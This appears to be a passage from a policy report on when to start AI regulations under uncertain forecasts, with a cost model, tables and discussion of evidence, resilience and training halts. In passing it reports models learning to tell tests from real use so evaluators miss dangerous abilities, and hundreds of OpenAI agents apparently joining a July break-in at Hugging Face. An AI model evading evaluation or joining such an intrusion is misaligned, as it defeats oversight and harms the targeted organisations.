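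One argument for requiring a court to act first is that an official who can halt a company's main product on suspicion can also use that power to punish the company. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the bill to protect itself because a "capricious executive branch" had already targeted it. He also says the draft handles security, models that escape containment and automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act does. An Anthropic spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies". After the backlash, Anthropic promised to revise the clause on state laws, which it admitted was "not precise enough" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

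A court-first rule could work faster if the judge could order a short pause on weaker evidence and demand full proof only for a longer one. Without such a step, the outcome in an uncertain case depends on who has to prove what. For example, METR judged Anthropic's own risk report probably right but far from adequate as proof. On that record, a government that had to prove imminent danger would lose and the model would stay in use, but if the law required Anthropic to prove the model safe, Anthropic would have to keep it off the market.

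## How to choose a start date for rules when the forecast is uncertain

When a legislature writes a fixed start date into a law, the rule may start years before the AI it is meant for and impose needless costs on companies and their customers, or it may start after that AI is already in use. In 1980 David Collingridge, who studied technology policy, described the difficulty behind this choice. People can easily change a technology while it is young, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, changing it is slow and expensive.

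*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) applies this "Collingridge dilemma" to AI and notes that Collingridge did not think it impossible to overcome. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two ways out, either keeping rules flexible or predicting possible futures as early as possible. Forecasts of AI still span several years, but a legislature can choose a sensible start date within that range if it can say whether starting too early or too late is worse, and by how much.

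### A month too early against a month too late

Let *T* be the unknown date on which AI reaches some capability, and *F*(*t*) the probability that this happens by date *t*. Each month that a rule is in force before *T* costs *e*, and each month after *T* without the rule costs *l*. If the rule starts on date *g*, its expected cost is:

*C*(*g*) = *e* · E[max(*T* − *g*, 0)] + *l* · E[max(*g* − *T*, 0)]

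To find the best date, consider postponing the rule by one month. If the capability hasn't arrived, which has probability 1 − *F*(*g*), this saves *e*. If it has arrived, it costs *l*. Postponing is worthwhile until the expected saving equals the expected cost:

*e* · (1 − *F*(*g*)) = *l* · *F*(*g*), so *F*(*g*) = *e* / (*e* + *l*)

If each day a rule starts late does nine times as much harm as each day it starts early, the rule should start when there is a 10 per cent chance that the capability has arrived. Newspaper sellers can use the same reasoning to decide how many copies to stock. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) mentions electricity grid operators, who have to decide how much power to hold in reserve.

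If starting too early is as harmful as starting too late by the same amount, the best start date is the median of the forecast. *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* (2018) explains that the most likely date is best only if every miss is equally bad, whatever its size. That is rarely true of a law, so even a reader who trusted *AI 2027* completely should not have used its most likely year as a deadline.

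Work on the rule has to begin earlier still, on date *g* − *L*, where *L* is the lead time.

### A worked example with METR's interval

Kwa and colleagues forecast that a one-month time horizon will arrive in mid-2029, with an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030. That leaves a 10% chance that it arrives before mid-2028. If starting a rule late does nine times as much harm as starting it early by the same amount, the rule should start in mid-2028. With a lead time of two years, drafting should begin in mid-2026.

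If the possible dates follow a bell curve, a rule that starts in mid-2028 has an average earliness of 12.4 months and an average lateness of 0.4 months. For a rule that starts on the central date, both averages are 3.7 months. If a month of lateness counts nine times as much as a month of earliness, starting on the central date is more than twice as bad as starting in mid-2028.

The next table shows the results for different assumptions about how harmful a late start is relative to an early one. It also shows the results if the interval is twice as wide, running from mid-2027 to mid-2031.

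| Cost of a late month compared with an early one | Chance of arrival by the best start date | Start, METR's interval | Start, interval twice as wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 times | 1% | September 2027 | November 2025 |
| 9 times | 10% | Mid-2028 | Mid-2027 |
| 3 times | 25% | December 2028 | June 2028 |
| The same | 50% | Mid-2029 | Mid-2029 |
| One-ninth | 90% | Mid-2030 | Mid-2031 |

If having the rules late is nine times as bad as having them early, uncertainty about the forecast is a reason to start sooner. Doubling that uncertainty brings the start forward by a year, and drafting should then begin in mid-2025.

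The last row shows the opposite case, where rules that start too early do more harm than rules that start too late. This could be true of a rule that keeps useful medical software off the market to prevent small errors that the maker can correct or compensate for. Drafting can then wait until mid-2028, or mid-2029 with the wider interval. Greater uncertainty is therefore a reason to leave a larger margin against the worse mistake, whether that is starting too early or too late.

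METR's interval did not allow for changes in the trend, which has since sped up and now points to about July 2027. If a legislature had relied on the published interval, its rule would take effect about a year after that, even though it counted being late as nine times as bad as being early. With the wider interval, the rule would take effect at about the right time. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing AI by Winter and Bullock, describes a similar mistake about solar power. For over a decade, forecasters expected its growth to level off or fall, but it continued at roughly 25 per cent a year.

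A legislature that begins a two-year process now would finish in December 2028, about 17 months after that projected date. Once the best date to start drafting has passed, the legislature can only start immediately and try to shorten the process. But whether the rule arrives in time also depends on the choice of milestone. If the danger comes from month-long projects at a real company, the projected date based on OpenAI's internal data is between August 2028 and May 2029, and a rule that starts in December 2028 might still be in time.

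### Forecasters with different medians

The August median forecasts of Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland for the arrival of an Automated Coder span 26 months. A legislature that considers each month a rule starts late nine times as bad as each month it starts early would instead use the date by which each forecaster sees a 10 per cent chance of arrival. Those dates run from January to June 2027, so the start dates implied by the three forecasts would differ by only five months.

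If starting rules too early is nine times as harmful as starting them too late, the relevant date is the one by which a forecast gives a 90 per cent chance of human-level autonomy. Across the forecasts, that date ranges from April 2030 to October 2070. People who fear premature rules therefore have to settle most of the argument about timelines before they can agree on a start date, unlike people who fear late ones.

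The philosopher Toby Ord has an even wider distribution. In an August interview with Robert Wiblin, he gave 2038 as his median for transformative AI, which he defines as AI that could take over the world and at least double the pace of scientific progress. He also said he couldn't rule out its arrival within nine months. *Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026) argues that people should hedge against early arrival now and prepare for a much later one. Someone who shares his median and sees a 10 per cent chance of arrival before 2029 should want a nine-to-one rule in force by 2029, nine years before the median.

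### Costs that don't add up month by month

In the model, every month of delay does the same harm. But if the monthly harm grew as fast as time horizons, doubling every 3.6 months, a year's delay would do about four times as much harm as six months' delay, rather than twice as much. The best start date would then be earlier than the formula gives.

The harm from an early rule doesn't always grow steadily either. A legislature that drafts too soon may write a rule for the wrong technology, and that mistake does harm however long the rule is in force. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, for example, left out general-purpose models. An expert quoted in *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey on European AI policy, said that the Act took years to draft and that many people still saw it as rushed and too early.

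Suppose that once a capability exists, each month without the rule carries a 1 per cent chance of an irreversible disaster, which does harm *X* and which the rule would prevent. The expected harm from a month's delay is then about *X*/100, so treating a month's delay as nine times as bad as introducing the rule a month early means treating the disaster as 900 times as bad as introducing it a month early. That ratio seems far too low if the disaster would kill millions and the rule requires a quarterly report, but it might be too high if the rule halts all AI training.

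If the harm is infinite, *e* / (*e* + *l*) is zero, and by the formula every rule should start immediately, even a useless one. Anyone who cites human extinction to argue for a particular rule therefore has to estimate how much that rule would reduce the risk.

Legislators can also repeal a rule, which limits the harm from starting too soon. Under Lifland's August distribution, a rule that starts in June 2027 has a one in ten chance of being premature by more than 43 years. If the rule expires after two years unless renewed, legislators can let it lapse. But an expiry date gives opponents a chance to end a rule just before people need it, and companies may put off complying if they expect it to lapse.

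### What waiting can buy

The formula treats *F* as fixed, but forecasts improve as evidence arrives. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that keeping one's options open has a value of its own when a decision is irreversible and its consequences are uncertain. *Metis AI* (2026) notes that they called this "quasi-option value".

Suppose a rule costs 10 units, which can't be recovered, and there is a 20 per cent chance that it will be needed. If legislators wait six months, they will find out whether they need it. If they do, they will adopt it then at the same cost, but the delay will have caused harm worth *d* units. Acting now costs 10 units, and waiting costs 0.2 · (10 + *d*) on average, which is less than 10 as long as *d* is below 40.

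That assumes the evidence will be conclusive. Suppose it is conclusive only with probability *r*, and that otherwise the legislators adopt the rule anyway, six months late. With *p* for the chance that the rule is needed and *c* for its cost, waiting is better if:

*r* · (1 − *p*) · *c* > *p* · *d*

The left side is the expected saving from avoiding an unnecessary rule, and the right side is the expected harm from the delay. If the evidence has a one in four chance of being conclusive, waiting is worthwhile only if *d* is below 10.

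The same trade-off appears in climate policy. According to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting can be best when scientists learn fast and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and fast tipping risks favour early action. AI looks more like the second case, because horizons probably grew more than threefold between May and November 2026, while METR had no suite that could reliably measure the best models.

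### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, calls the choice between acting on weak evidence and waiting for strong evidence the "evidence dilemma". It explains that evidence about AI arrives slowly because companies keep much of it private and competition gives them reasons to release models before testing them thoroughly. Models have also become better at telling a test from real use, so an evaluator may miss a dangerous ability.

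This is the strongest argument for acting early, because time alone won't remove any of these obstacles. A legislature that waits a year for conclusive evidence may be no better informed about what a company's internal models can do. Even what experts publish can quickly go out of date. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could reliably finish some coding tasks that take a person about half an hour. Three months later, METR reported an 80% time horizon of just over three hours.

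But Bengio and colleagues also warn that early action can entrench measures that don't work, and they make no policy recommendations. Quoting their dilemma therefore doesn't show that a particular rule is worth having. The contributors disagree about that. They include Stephen Casper, Rishi Bommasani, Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and Daron Acemoglu, who have published quite different views on when governments should act.

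### Rules that produce evidence

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that ignorance is a reason to pass some rules sooner. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a poor reason to postpone a label, because the label gives people the information they lack.

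They list 15 such measures, including registration of large models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025 they counted only one of the 15, a government institute that studies AI safety, as fully in place in the United States. California and New York have since put several others into law.

These measures raise *r*, the chance in the waiting formula that the evidence will be conclusive. METR's assessment of Anthropic was heavily redacted. One of the measures, proposed by Casper and colleagues, would let companies redact the public version of such documents but require them to give the authorities the full one. Under that rule, officials could have checked METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up.

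*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) makes a similar argument about businesses deciding whether to adopt AI. A firm that only waits stays flexible but learns nothing about its needs, while one that runs a small trial learns something and can still decide later. A reporting duty can serve the same purpose for a legislature.

Process rules have downsides too, and Casper and colleagues probably understate them. They call the downside of registration practically negligible, which is plausible if registering only means filling in a form. An outside assessment of a frontier model takes much more work. For example, METR's team spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic on a single question. Reports are also useful only if a government has people who can understand them, and companies may write less down if they expect a court to read it. Casper and colleagues would address the last problem by making the documents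 compulsory.

Bommasani and 16 co-authors took a more cautious position in a 2024 article, which called for "highly committal" policies to meet a high standard of evidence and proposed a plan to match policy responses to different conditions in advance. Casper and colleagues object that the plan was too vague to act on and that industry can use calls for more evidence to delay action. They quote a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence".

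In 2025 Bommasani and several of the same colleagues proposed more specifically that governments encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more about safety, and protect outside researchers who test models in good faith. Companies' terms of service can forbid such testing. So both groups would start collecting evidence now, and they differ mainly over how much a government needs before it restricts what companies can do.

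### Building capacity before writing restrictions

A legislature can also keep its options open by shortening its lead time. Under the strategy of *Radical Optionality*, as Bullock (2026) describes it, governments avoid over-regulating in the short term while they build the capacity to regulate very advanced AI if it arrives. Winter and Bullock warn that a government that starts building this capacity only when the risks are unmistakable will probably have missed its chance to respond proportionately.

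In the example with METR's interval, if the process takes two years, drafting must begin in mid-2026 for a rule to start in mid-2028. If a trained agency with the necessary legal powers could finish in six months, drafting could begin at the end of 2027. This would give legislators 18 more months of evidence without delaying the rule. But if they keep putting off using the power because the evidence seems slightly too weak, the rule will be late despite the money spent on the agency.

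### Resilience and the case for restraint

Kapoor and Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should rely much less on predicting dangerous AI and much more on preparing society to withstand it. They make this case in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute as a reply to Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). They call a measure "extraordinary" if it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for that harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They think the more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification should be.

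Their main practical argument is that restrictions on AI models can't last. Nuclear controls depend on enriched uranium being hard to obtain, but the techniques for building AI are widely known. Freely downloadable models are only months behind the best ones, so a government that wanted to limit access to a capability would have to control more and more research and publishing. They would rather put the effort into better security for hospitals and power grids, checks on orders for synthetic DNA, and other defences that also work against threats besides AI. Software that finds security flaws faster than any person can has been freely available for years, and defenders have made it one of their main tools.

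In the model, resilience lowers *l*, because a society that can absorb an attack loses less from each month without a rule. If resilience made starting a month late three times as harmful as starting a month early, instead of nine times, the best start date in the METR example would move from mid-2028 to December 2028, giving legislators about six more months.

But defences have a lead time too. Small hospitals and local water companies can't rebuild their computer systems in the few months before a dangerous capability spreads, so the work has to begin on the basis of a forecast. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that restricting access may help in the short run and that governments have invested too little in resilience. If the underinvestment continues, *l* stays high and the case for restrictions gets stronger. Kapoor and Narayanan want to avoid extraordinary measures, but they say that governments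 that don't prepare may be forced into them.

Resilience also does more to protect outsiders than to control a developer's own agents. Stronger defences at Hugging Face might have stopped the July break-in, but no one would have learned from them why hundreds of OpenAI's agents had joined it.

The two sides also cite different historical cases. Casper and colleagues cite tobacco and fossil fuels, where delay did great harm. Kapoor and Narayanan cite American limits on encryption software, which would have held back online banking and shopping if the government hadn't eventually dropped them. The examples are real, but each side chose them knowing the outcomes, so they don't show how often early fears turn out to be right.

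### Slow adoption while people learn

The economist Daron Acemoglu and his co-author Todd Lensman offer a formal argument for gradual adoption. In the model of Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, each sector of an economy chooses when to switch to a technology that grows faster than the old one but might prove disastrous. If a disaster occurs, some sectors can't switch back. As long as none occurs, people become more confident that none will. If μ is the probability that the technology is of the disastrous kind and λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster would then strike, this probability changes at the rate:

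dμ/d*t* = −λ · μ · (1 − μ)

Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20 per cent initial probability (μ) that the technology can cause a disaster. If it can, they set the disaster's arrival rate (λ) at 0.05 a year, so it would take 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, μ has fallen only to about 8 per cent. In their model, it is therefore best to let the safest sectors adopt the technology first and the others much later. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 per cent.

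A better technology should spread more slowly for two reasons. The damage from misuse grows with the technology's power, and fast growth means that a delay sacrifices little of the total benefit, most of which lies in the distant future anyway. The second effect is extreme in the paper's example. It discounts the future at 4 per cent a year, barely more than the 3.8 per cent growth rate, so a delay sacrifices almost none of the benefit. The 60-year figure depends heavily on that discount rate and is not a guide to when AI should be in general use.

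Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn about the danger equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. They acknowledge that early use may help people learn, in which case a slow rollout would delay the evidence. Their model also doesn't cover a company that uses AI to develop its next AI system, which could become dangerous before any other sector adopts it.

Their policy proposal needs less precision than their dates. Under their "regulatory sandbox", low-risk sectors may use the technology freely, while the sectors with the most potential for harm must wait until a set date. They prove that some version of this is better than having no rules if companies bear only part of the damage they cause. The restriction starts at once, and the difficult choice is when to end it.

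### From reports to a halt in training

A single start date for "AI regulation" makes little sense because *e* differs so much between measures. The next table orders some measures from cheap and easily reversed to expensive and hard to reverse. The cost ratios are illustrative, and the last column follows from them.

| Measure | Cost if it comes too early | How easily it can be undone | Late month compared with early one | Start when the chance of arrival reaches |
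|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports, model registration | Staff time | Companies stop filing | 99 times | 1% |
| Outside audits, better protection of model weights | Money and some delay | The money is gone, but the security remains useful | 19 times | 5% |
| A waiting period before a company uses or releases a new model | Months of lost use | It can expire automatically | 4 times | 20% |
| A halt in training | Lost benefits, and perhaps a lost lead over rivals | Training can resume, but a lost lead may not return | The same | 50% |

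In August, Kokotajlo and Halstead gave a 10 per cent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2027. If those forecasts are right, the measures in the first two rows should already be in force. Someone who thinks an Automated Coder is decades away might still want the reports, since a 1 per cent chance is enough to justify them.

The last row is the most disputed. Lifland wants a pause as soon as possible even though his August median for an Automated Coder was January 2030, so he evidently thinks a late halt would be far worse than an early one. Amodei fears losing the lead to authoritarian states, so he thinks an early halt could itself cause a disaster. This disagreement is mostly about *e* and *l*, so a better forecast of the arrival date would not settle it.

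A legislature can create the power to halt training long before anyone uses it. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would work this way. Until officials issue an order, the power places little burden on developers beyond the risk that a government will abuse it. Legislators can therefore start drafting it while the chance of human-level AI autonomy arriving is still low, even if the halt itself should wait for much stronger evidence.
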